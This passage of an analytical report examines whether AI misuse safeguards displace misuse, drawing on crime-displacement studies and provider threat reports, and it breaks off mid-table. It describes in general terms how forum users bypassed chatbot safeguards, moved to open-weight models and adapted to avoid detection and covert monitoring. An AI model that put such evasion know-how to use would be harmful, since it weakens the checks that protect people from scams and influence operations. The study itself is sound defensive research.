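Other reviews have also found that full displacement is rare. In 1994, René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no displacement in 22 and only partial displacement in the other 33. A 2011 analysis pooled 16 evaluations of police operations and found significantly less crime in the targeted areas. Crime also tended to fall in the surrounding areas, but that change was not statistically significant.

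One objection is that researchers look only a street or two away, and offenders may travel further. A 2014 analysis tested this by pooling 20 studies of measures that covered medium-sized or large areas. Crime fell there too, and the analysis found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews and concluded that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Such reviews often include the same evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 17 independent reviews would be.

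Most of these studies compare one area with another. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) instead compares protected and unprotected cars across the whole of the Netherlands. An electronic immobiliser prevents a thief from starting a car without its key. The European Union made it compulsory in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers prepared early, so the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. The year of manufacture largely determined which cars had it, which makes its effect easier to separate from the effect of owners' caution, since cautious owners normally buy more security and also take more care.

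Van Ours and Vollaard followed thefts of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008, controlling for the car's age, the model and the general trend in each year. The immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. But once protected cars were on the market, older cars without the device were 26% more likely to be stolen, though this estimate was imprecise. Subtracting the second figure from the first gave a net reduction of 46%, so displacement offset roughly a third of the gain. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars with a €50 device, or €1,700 in total. Thefts of motorcycles, an obvious alternative, continued to decline.

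Two features of the rule limited displacement, and AI safeguards currently lack both. The rule applied to every manufacturer, so a thief who wanted a new car could not switch to a less protected brand. The supply of unprotected cars also shrank every year as owners scrapped them. By contrast, each AI provider largely sets its own safeguards, and the supply of open-weight models keeps growing.

The effect also depended on what the thief wanted. A professional who sold nearly new cars ran out of easy targets within a few years, but a joyrider could keep stealing old cars until those were scrapped. A misuser who needs the best available model is in the professional's position. Someone who wants to generate short political comments is more like the joyrider, except that the old models will still be available in twenty years.

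### The Bogotá trial

The most serious challenge to this reassuring record is an experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, reported in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017). In 2016 the city was about to concentrate police patrols and municipal services on its more dangerous streets. The researchers worked with the city to select 1,919 street segments, each a stretch between two junctions, and randomly assigned them to extra patrols, extra services, both or neither. For eight months, the 756 segments in the patrol group received 77 minutes of police time a day on top of the usual 92. Contractors repaired lights and cleared rubbish on 201 segments. The city hired no extra officers, and the streets that gave up patrol time lost only about a minute a day each.

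The trial's main advantage was its size. The median study of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the worst streets, has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. A study that small can miss a large increase in crime in the surrounding area, particularly if the crime spreads thinly over many streets. Blattman and colleagues could track almost 78,000 street segments within 250 metres of the experiment.

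They also accounted for displacement into the comparison group, which smaller trials can usually ignore. If thieves leave a patrolled street for an unpatrolled comparison street, crime falls on the first and rises on the second, so the patrols look more effective than they were. The researchers therefore sorted the comparison streets by distance from the nearest treated street, into bands of under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and over 500 metres. They could then look for displacement in the nearer bands and judge the patrols against streets too far away to be affected by it.

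On the targeted streets, neither measure alone produced a statistically significant fall in crime, but the two together cut reported crime by 57%. Crime rose slightly on nearby streets, however. Across the city, the best estimate was an increase of about 1,000 reported crimes, or 2.6%, over the eight months. That is about one more crime for every 78 surrounding street segments, too few for residents to notice.

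Blattman and colleagues added up the effects on treated and neighbouring streets. They estimated that reported property crimes rose by 1,384 across the city and violent crimes fell by 369, including 86 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. They suggest that thieves have a sustained motive and so go elsewhere, while a drunken fight that a passing patrol prevents may never happen.

The 90% confidence interval for total crime includes zero, so the trial does not prove that the policy increased crime overall. The rise in property crime is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the fall in violent crime is not significant even by that standard. The trial does rule out a large benefit. The 2018 version of the paper excluded a citywide reduction in crime of more than 1 to 2%, and a later version put the limit at 2 to 3%.

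The Bogotá experiment tested an increase in ordinary policing. Many of the American programmes behind the favourable reviews did something different, such as working with residents on the causes of a local problem, which may explain much of their success. Natural experiments in London and Buenos Aires, where police guarded certain areas around the clock, found no displacement to nearby streets. But Blattman and colleagues also cite evidence of displacement beyond Bogotá. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after a crackdown, and in an experiment in India, drunk drivers took other roads to avoid checkpoints. A large trial in Medellín, Colombia, found small direct effects on crime and no sign that the benefits spread.

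The trial does not overturn the earlier positive results, but it weakens the inference from "no displacement found" to "no displacement". It also suggests that an average across all types of crime is a poor guide to any one type. Influence operations and scams take planning and a lasting motive, so the property crime result is more relevant to them.

### When offenders change their method

Alley gates, which close the passages behind rows of houses, show that crime can fall even when offenders change their method. In one British scheme, burglars who could no longer reach the back of a house increasingly came in through the front. This shift took some time to appear, and burglary in the area still fell substantially. The front door was a worse way in because it faces the street.

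In two better-known cases, the alternative worked nearly as well as the original method. Britain introduced chip-and-PIN payment cards in the mid-2000s, replacing the signature with a four-digit code and the magnetic stripe with a chip that is much harder to copy. Fraud in British shops fell sharply. But nobody inserts a card when paying by phone or online, and losses from these remote purchases roughly doubled between 2004 and 2008, to more than £300 million a year, according to industry figures. Total card fraud dipped at first and then rose above its 2004 level. Online shopping was growing rapidly and would have brought more fraud anyway, so displacement accounts for only part of the rise.

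The other case concerns terrorism. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973. In a 1993 article on the effectiveness of anti-terrorism policies, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed quarterly counts of different kinds of international terrorist attack between 1968 and 1988. Their model allowed each kind of attack to affect the others, so they could check whether one rose when a policy suppressed another. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Attacks on American embassies also fell after the government fortified them, but assassinations rose. That looks like malign displacement, since the occupants of an embassy often survive an attack on the building.

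The barriers made passengers safer from hijackers and shopkeepers safer from fraudsters with copied cards. But in both cases, organised offenders had a lasting goal and could reach it by a route the barrier did not cover. A propagandist blocked by a safeguard on one hosted model is in much the same position.

### From nearby streets to other models

Nearly all the evidence on whether crime moves to other places depends on physical distance. A burglar who leaves his neighbourhood has to travel, learn the layout and worry about unfamiliar neighbours, but a banned ChatGPT user can open another chatbot within a minute and enter the same request word for word. The average from Guerette and Bowers's review therefore can't tell us how often AI misuse moves.

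Familiarity still matters online, but it depends on skill and habit rather than physical distance. Under the Center's rule about the easiest change, a blocked user would first reword the request, then try a new account, then another hosted chatbot. Running an open-weight model on rented or private hardware is harder for someone who has never done it. An old troll farm may find it easier to go back to human writers, since it already knows how to manage them.

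The existence of alternatives is now the easiest of the hydraulic argument's four premises to accept. Only people who need the strongest models, such as the most ambitious hackers, may have to wait, in which case their misuse is displaced to a later time. Motivation varies much more. A government employee assigned to run a campaign will keep looking for a way, while a teenager who wanted to make one cruel picture may lose interest.

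How much people know about the alternatives and how easily they can switch depend partly on what they were using before. If an organisation already uses several models and one refuses a task, its staff give the task to another without having to learn anything new.

Displaced misuse can also spread out. The extra crime in Bogotá was hard to detect on any single street, and the researchers found it only because they had comparable records for the whole city. If a banned network divides its work among five chatbots and two local models, each provider may see too little to recognise a campaign, and nobody has comparable records of misuse across all AI systems.

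### What providers have seen

Providers' threat reports, which describe the misuse they have found and stopped, are the closest thing to direct evidence of displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), published after the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, describes offenders increasingly using several models. In one case, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and Anthropic later disrupted an operation on its own service that OpenAI traced to the same people. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

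When the Russian operation "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after its 2024 ban, it made far fewer images with OpenAI's models and concentrated on text. It also had ChatGPT write instructions for generating videos, apparently for use in another company's model, which OpenAI could not identify. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign influence operations, reported that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta had exposed it. The ban and the publicity may have reduced one kind of output while the operators put more effort into another. Their audience remained small. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total.

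Large scam centres are persistent too, and OpenAI found that they very often start again with a few changes after a disruption. One Cambodian operation told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported it, apparently to explain why WhatsApp had banned its investment groups. In a separate case, people who asked ChatGPT in Chinese for help with phishing (using deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware) also asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI doesn't know whether they did so.

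OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the clearest example of a refusal that failed to stop a campaign. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The plan had six parts, including negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had gone ahead and kept five of the six themes.

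The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The user's other reports described an organisation that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. It already had alternatives before ChatGPT refused anything. The user also kept using ChatGPT for office work, so only one task moved elsewhere.

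The campaign achieved very little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, because the operators needed accounts to reach Japanese readers but could write their material without ChatGPT.

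Cases like these show that displacement happens, but they reveal little about how often. An operator found on a second model after a ban may not have moved there because of it. In the 1980s, after police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, some officers concluded that the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. In fact, the dealers there sold heroin, none of them came from the marijuana market, and their trade, which officers had only started to notice, was older than the market police had closed. Similarly, an influence operation may have used two models from the beginning, and the investigation after a ban may uncover the second.

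Threat reports are also a skewed sample. Investigators have more to write about when a network returns than when it vanishes, so the reports probably make offenders look more persistent than they are. But a provider sees only its own service, so it misses most moves to other models. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that it was "only one part of the world of AI", and welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports for giving a fuller picture. Still, when a banned user never comes back, OpenAI cannot tell whether that person has given up or downloaded an open-weight model such as Qwen.

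## Diffusion of benefits: when a barrier protects more than it covers

A ban can also deter people who were never banned. This is diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. For example, someone who hears that OpenAI closed a friend's account may decide not to try the same thing on Claude, in which case OpenAI's safeguard has also protected a competitor's service.

Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" because researchers had been giving the effect different names, such as "halo" and "free bonus". They excluded knock-on effects with an obvious cause. In Finsbury Park, for example, burglary and car theft fell along with the sex trade, probably because the people responsible no longer had a reason to visit. Diffusion is harder to explain, because offenders changed their behaviour even though they could have carried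 on as before. Guerette and Bowers's review suggests that it is about as common as displacement.

### Deterrence and discouragement

Clarke and Weisburd identify two mechanisms for diffusion. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. In a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England, two had working cameras and three had dummies, but vandalism and graffiti fell sharply on all 80. Staff had driven one of the "video buses" round local schools, and the cameras had helped to catch several young vandals, with plenty of publicity. The children knew that a camera could identify them but not which buses had one.

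When security staff at an electronics warehouse in New Jersey began counting the camcorders and video recorders every day, theft of those items fell, and so did theft of radar detectors and portable CD players, which nobody was counting. At the University of Surrey, new cameras covered three of four car parks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents to 65 in a year, and that they fell just as much in the car park without coverage. Guards also used the cameras to make six arrests in the first few months, so part of the fall may have come from catching a few prolific thieves.

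Discouragement occurs when the remaining opportunities no longer seem worth the effort, even though the risk of arrest is unchanged. Burglars on one British housing estate targeted the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the whole estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding a full coin meter in any given home. In London, post offices put up screens to stop robbers reaching over the counter, and robberies of staff and customers in front of the screens also fell.

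Clarke and Weisburd collected examples that other researchers had found by accident, and some may be coincidences. When cameras were installed in certain London Underground stations, for instance, thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations. The original researchers attributed this to chance, while Clarke and Weisburd suspected diffusion, and the figures fit either explanation. Weisburd later looked for the effect deliberately in Jersey City, at two sites where police were targeting drug dealing and prostitution. The benefits spread to the surrounding areas, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Weisburd*. In Bogotá, however, Blattman and colleagues found that crime in the surrounding streets probably rose.

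### A hidden tracker in American cars

Car theft offers a better test of whether offenders' uncertainty matters, because manufacturers and dealers supplied the same device in two ways. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in the car. When the owner reports a theft, the transmitter is switched on remotely and the police follow its signal. In the United States, police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had one, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall.

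American buyers got no warning sticker, so a car with LoJack was as likely to be stolen as the one parked next to it. Any fall in theft therefore had to benefit owners with and without LoJack. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, looked for such a fall. According to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame teaching slides on the study, it followed 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, with data on the local economy, policing and age structure. LoJack arrived in different places at different times, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994.

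Car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes barely changed. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJack trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. The city figures are raw declines and probably overstate LoJack's effect, because crime was changing quickly in those years and the LoJack cities already had more car theft than average.

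The size of the effect is puzzling, because only about 2% of cars in a market had a tracker after five years. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, sets out the thief's decision in a way that makes the puzzle clear. A thief steals a car if

*B*(1 − *P*) − *JP* ≥ *C*

where *B* is what a buyer will pay for the car, *P* the chance of being caught or losing the car before delivery, *J* the cost of going to jail and *C* the cost of carrying out the theft. Suppose *P* equals *q* for a car with a tracker and *r* for a car without one, and a share *γ* of cars have trackers. If thieves can't tell which, every car carries the same risk, *r* + *γ*(*q* − *r*). With *γ* at 2%, that is at most two percentage points higher than before, which would put off few thieves who knew the odds.

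One possible answer is that they didn't know the odds and overestimated them, as the children on the buses did. The other is that the risk adds up with repetition. A "chop shop", which breaks up stolen cars for parts, may handle dozens a year. If 3% of cars have trackers, a shop that takes in 50 cars has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. Police in Los Angeles broke up 53 chop shops with LoJack's help. Some of the benefit to other drivers may therefore have come from putting the thieves' customers out of business, which doesn't depend on anyone being uncertain about the odds.

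### A publicised tracker in Mexico

Ford had exclusive use of LoJack in Mexico and installed it free in certain new models, starting in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and expanding to three more states in 2002. Its dealers advertised which models had LoJack, so a thief who knew the advertisements could recognize a protected car on sight.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. Displacement could distort a comparison between states, as it could between streets in Bogotá, so the study compared thefts from each group of cars with earlier thefts from the same group, adjusting for each state's trend, the cars' age and the number on the road.

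| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models, LoJack states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| Same models, other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models, LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%), not significant |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 (+5%), not significant |

Thieves stole about half as many of the protected cars, but 18% of that reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without LoJack. In the nearest states, within 320 kilometres, the risk of theft for those models rose by 156%, probably because the trade in stolen parts depends on the model of the car and much less on where it was stolen.

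The 18% includes only the displacement that the study could detect. Other models in the LoJack states were so numerous that a small percentage change in their thefts would outweigh everything else in the table. Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more, and an increase of 165 would cancel the whole gain. The 2008 version of the paper used a different analysis and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented.

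The two studies are not a clean experiment on visibility, because Mexico and the United States differ in many ways besides the advertising, including their police forces. But the results fit the theory. Thieves faced a small risk with every car where the tracker was hidden, but could tell which cars were safe to steal where it was advertised.

### Refusals and covert monitoring

Like the Ford advertisements, a refusal shows where the protection is. The user learns at once which request failed on which service, and can try it on another chatbot. Under covert monitoring, the user gets an answer but doesn't know whether anyone will read the conversation, connect it with other accounts or pass it on. If users suspect that every hosted model is monitored, one provider's monitoring may also protect the others.

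Each abusive output adds to the risk of being caught, as each stolen car does for a chop shop. If every output has an independent 0.1% chance of being detected, somebody who generates a thousand fake comments has a 63% chance of losing the account at least once, while somebody who wants one abusive image has a 0.1% chance of being caught. Hidden monitoring is therefore a greater threat to people who work in bulk, unless the occasional user overestimates the risk.

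The analogy fails for open-weight models. A person who runs one at home knows that its developer isn't watching, just as a Mexican thief knew which cars had no tracker. Uncertainty about monitoring can spread among hosted models but not to open-weight ones, and a user who becomes nervous about all hosted models has a reason to download a model instead.

Refusals might still reduce misuse of other chatbots by discouraging people from trying them. A teenager whose request one chatbot refuses may assume the others would refuse it too, and not check. This is a guess about AI users, but a plausible one, since many of the burglars Bennett and Wright studied gave up for the day after a setback.

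### Sharing information after a ban

Providers can extend a ban's effect by sharing indicators, such as email addresses or web domains, that help others recognise the same people. In one of OpenAI's cases from 2025, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Any other service that had the address could check what its owner was doing there. Sharing is useful because, as OpenAI wrote in February 2026, threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. An influence operation, for example, needs social media accounts as well as a chatbot.

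In Musser's model, sharing raises the cost ceiling only for offenders whose next-best alternative is another hosted model, not an open-weight one.

OpenAI shared indicators with partners after banning a group of Russian-speaking malware developers and, separately, a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In its write-ups of the two cases, OpenAI doesn't mention how many accounts its partners closed or whether the operations shrank. The write-ups are evidence that companies share information, but not of how much misuse this sharing prevents.

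Anyone can use public threat reports, including investigators with no private arrangement to share information. OpenAI matched the Korean-language accounts to a phishing campaign that the security firm Trellix had described, and a Chinese-language cluster to groups that Proofpoint and Volexity had written about. It had traced "A2Z" the same way. Anthropic hopes its own cases will help other developers recognise similar patterns.

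Reports might also deter people who read about them in the press. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) covered the campaign for the International Burke Institute, and Baptista and Vicens's *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026), written for Reuters, summarised Anthropic's most notable cases. Would-be offenders could have read these articles, but it is unknown whether any did and changed their plans. The closest evidence is the fall in AI-generated images from "Stop News", but that is a single case, and OpenAI had banned those operators as well as exposing them.

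The argument for common standards across providers rests on analogy. The Dutch immobiliser rule covered every new car, so thieves could not switch to a brand whose new cars were less protected. Australian banks made themselves much harder to rob in the late 1980s, and robberies of shops, petrol stations and betting shops fell too, perhaps because robbers decided that this kind of crime was no longer worthwhile. If every large provider ran similar checks, a blocked user might likewise decide that trying to misuse chatbots was not worthwhile.

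There is also an economic reason not to leave safeguards to each company. Ayres and Levitt calculated that LoJack buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit of their trackers, so drivers bought far too few. A provider that pays for investigators and shares their findings similarly loses much of the benefit to its competitors and their users. Visible safeguards create the opposite problem, because each provider can improve its own record by driving misusers elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that governments should handle car theft at a level that covers both the state that gains and the state that loses. The same reasoning favours common rules for AI providers, although these would not solve the problem of models that no provider hosts.

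### When offenders learn the real risk

Offenders' exaggerated fear of being caught lasts only until they discover the real risk. Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that some crackdowns on drunk driving lost their effect once drivers realised how small that risk was. Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns and found that some of the effect outlasted the crackdown in five of the six studies that measured this. He suggested moving crackdowns around at random, so that offenders never learn the current odds. A provider could similarly vary which accounts it reviews and how long it waits before closing them.

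People who misuse AI can easily learn from one another. The Russian-speaking malware developers posted about their activities in a Telegram channel. A scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, or removed them by hand, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of machine writing. Publicity that warns offenders can also teach them what investigators look for. Anthropic reports that the more sophisticated groups test its safeguards continuously, and they will presumably work out the real detection rate sooner than a teenager acting alone. Even a short-lived bluff may still be worthwhile. Clarke and Weisburd point out that if an offence is a fad, the bluff may last until the fad is over.

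Secrecy also harms honest users. If any user might be monitored, the provider must be able to read everyone's conversations, and much of what it flags will be ambiguous. OpenAI places translating a text, modifying code and building a website in a "gray zone", where the same request could come from a criminal or an ordinary customer. Someone who loses an account without learning why has little to put in an appeal, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that the appeal often goes to another AI system. If the provider has also shared that person's details, other services may act on the same mistake.

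But diffusion can occur even when providers disclose that they monitor. When phone companies in New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which displays the number of an incoming call, annoying calls fell by about 20% although only 1 to 2% of customers had the device. Callers knew it existed but not who had it. A provider could likewise announce that it monitors conversations, publish its rules and tell banned users which one they broke, while keeping its detection methods secret. Each explanation would still give a determined offender a hint about how they were detected.

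## Which offenders give up and which persist

In the cost model, offenders give up when the misuse is worth less to them than it would cost by any route, that is, when *b* is less than both *c* + *f* and *c*₂. All of these quantities vary from person to person, so a refusal that ends one person's attempt may delay another's by ten minutes.

Motive sets *b*, and people with a lasting motive such as profit look for another route, as thieves in Bogotá seem to have done. Skill reduces *f*, because a skilled user finds a bypass sooner, and *c*₂, because the same user can run an open-weight model. Money can partly replace skill. Someone who has never heard of open-weight models may have to do the work by hand, which makes *c*₂ higher.

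Working in a group changes several of these factors at once. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that groups can turn information into working capability by pooling skills and equipment, whereas lone actors still lack expertise and struggle with the physical work. A group can also spread the cost of setting up a model over many jobs and keep working if one member loses an account. One refused request did little to hinder the organisation behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

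### Opportunistic and determined offenders

People often divide offenders into opportunistic ones, who misuse a tool because it is easy and tend to stop when it is not, and determined ones, who have the motive and means to look for another route. These labels are nearly circular because they describe how people respond to a barrier, so they can't be used to predict that response. "Determined" also combines motive with means, and many people have only one.

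A fraudster who could set up an open-weight model in an evening might still use ChatGPT because it is already open in his browser. If the chatbot refuses to write his scam messages, he may act like an opportunistic offender and go back to his old templates instead of switching models. The safeguard would then stop him from misusing AI but not from committing fraud, and it would reduce harm only if the templates fool fewer people than the chatbot's messages would have.

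Some novices buy help instead of giving up. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) describes a forum user who offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up an AI system that would answer questions about illegal hacking. At least two people offered to help. Others on the forums advertised custom-built tools, including one that phones victims and talks to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, underground markets also sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that most small criminals will use services that package advanced skills rather than become advanced hackers themselves.

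Offenders who buy help risk being cheated by the seller. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products across 50 discussions, and 21 of them came up only once or twice. Some looked unfinished or vanished within months. An experienced buyer can tell a working product from a fake, but a novice often can't, so the novice's *c*₂ is higher than the advertised price.

Separate attributes predict behaviour better than the two labels do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* uses six attributes and divides one, technical sophistication, into five levels. A "basic" user types prompts into an existing service, an "intermediate" one runs a model independently, and an "expert" can alter the model's weights. The step from basic to intermediate matters most for safeguards on hosted models, because an intermediate user no longer depends on the provider. The novice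 with $120 an hour is trying to hire someone to take that step.

### Novices and skilled users on cybercrime forums

The most detailed evidence on the effects of these differences comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI or related terms and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover the range of topics, and the rest identified with a language model as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

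Novices gained little from chatbots. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI" chatbots, which sellers advertised as unrestricted, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had used them to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent makers of one such product took it off the market and admitted that anyone could get similar results from a free open-weight model. Ready-made attack scripts, which novices could already download or buy, remained more useful to them than code from a chatbot.

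Skilled users gained modestly, saving time on routine programming much as they had by looking up error messages or copying examples. To benefit, they had to know what to ask for and recognise mistakes in the answer. AI made more difference in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, though these still took a lot of human work.

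Early on, forum users had some success getting past the safeguards on mainstream chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that bypasses were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models on their own machines, where a bypass keeps working because no provider can update the model. But those models were slower, generally much less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add effective friction for novices who want to use AI at scale, but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

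The complaints are good evidence that safeguards made misuse more troublesome, but weaker evidence that safeguards explain why novices achieved so little. Novices also failed with Dark AI products, which were supposed to have no safeguards. Those products often ran on poor models, so a novice with unrestricted access to a leading model might have done better. But the forum users' explanation, that you need to understand code to use AI-written code, would apply to that novice too. Lack of skill and the safeguards probably both held novices back, and the study had no comparison group that could separate their effects.

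Image abuse offers clearer evidence of safeguards that stopped only some people. In 2023, a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of women to customers who chose the victims. Hughes and colleagues argue that such services would have few customers if anyone could easily make the pictures, as became possible with X's Grok in early 2026. But the customers still got their pictures, so the safeguards deterred only people unwilling to pay or to deal with a criminal.

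### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. From January, coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude, spread through the forums, as they did in the software industry. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get useful results, while people who could already program benefited. Bypasses became more elaborate as AI companies closed the simpler ones, and scammers sold fake access to Claude.

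Most of this use was for ordinary programming in support of an illegal business, such as building its website. These requests look legitimate, so refusals do little to reduce the main benefit that skilled offenders get from AI. Even so, forum members often announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

### Who is missing from the forums

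The CrimeBB study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about states, large criminal groups or invitation-only communities. Successful users may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally have produced a trade in tools and tutorials, and they found hardly any. Their argument is persuasive for techniques that people can sell, but less so for those that are worth more if kept secret.

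The forum data also leave out people who give up easily. Someone who drops an idea after one refusal has no reason to join a cybercrime forum and complain. The novices in the study had already sought out a criminal community, so safeguards may discourage more of the general public than the forum data suggest.

Dupont and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on the most skilled offenders. They examined 163 discussions from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including XSS and Exploit.in, which vet their members. They rated 40% of the discussions as low in technical skill and 32% as high. These users, too, had to choose between capable commercial models with restrictions and weaker models of their own. They valued open-weight models mainly for privacy and the lack of restrictions, and less for price. Dupont and colleagues caution that members may withhold their best knowledge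 and that some are probably undercover security analysts.

Anthropic's own findings are more worrying. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, and more low- and mid-skilled users were asking Claude for help during live attacks, not just while preparing for them.

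The scores measure how concerning an account was, not whether its attacks succeeded. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught and had enough information to classify, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. In September 2026, Anthropic made the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples was a lone political hacker who sustained a campaign against several victims, but Anthropic described its cases as notable rather than typical.

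These findings are consistent with the forum research if most novices fail but a few do serious damage. In that case, the number of people who give up is a poor measure of the harm a safeguard prevents.

### Counting offenders and counting harm

If a safeguard makes 80% of offenders give up, but those people caused only 10% of the harm, harm falls by only 10%. A provider that counted offenders would still report an 80% success rate. If 1,000 offenders together cause 1,000 units of harm, for example, the 800 who give up account for 100 units and the 200 who persist account for 900. Those who persist are therefore, on average, 36 times as harmful as those who give up.

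It is unknown how concentrated AI misuse is, but research on fraud gives some idea. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments by 50,761 accounts from February 2018 to January 2026, and grouped the communities by six stages of fraud, from hacking to money laundering.

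The 8.8% of accounts that were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content. The typical other account wrote two posts or comments and was active for less than a day. Eighty-nine accounts were active across nearly the whole process and wrote 6.8% of the content, almost 40 times their share of the membership.

By Sundriyal and colleagues' own figures, the casual 91% of accounts wrote 51.6% of the posts, which contradicts their inference that removing those accounts would have a negligible effect on output. If posts were a good measure of harm, driving all of them away would cut harm by about half. That is far more than in the 80% example but still much less than the 91% fall in accounts.

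Posts are at best a rough measure of harm, because a successful money launderer may write little and a beginner's question may harm nobody. Some short-lived accounts may also belong to experienced offenders who change names to avoid the police.

The Dread study supports the conclusion of Hughes and colleagues that AI had not transformed the business. Only 0.3% of posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions came from the hacking community. The communities for exploiting banks and laundering money produced eight mentions between them. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their findings only partly support the idea that AI makes it easier to get into crime. But someone who has a chatbot polish a scam message has little reason to mention it, so the study may miss the most ordinary uses.

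For high-volume harms such as spam, scams and fake comments, a safeguard can also help by slowing the people who persist, because each blocked message reduces harm even if thousands get through. If the 200 remaining offenders in the example each do a third less damage because they keep losing accounts, harm falls by another 300 units and the total reduction rises from 10% to 40%. Safeguards reduce harm even more when many people each do a little of it. If most abusive images came from people who made one or two each, making 80% of them give up would prevent close to 80% of the images.

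### When one success is enough

The risk of a single catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, is calculated differently. If *n* people each have an independent chance *s* of causing one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With 100 people and a 1% chance each, the risk is about 63%. If friction makes 80 of them give up, the risk falls to about 18%.

| People still trying | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one disaster |
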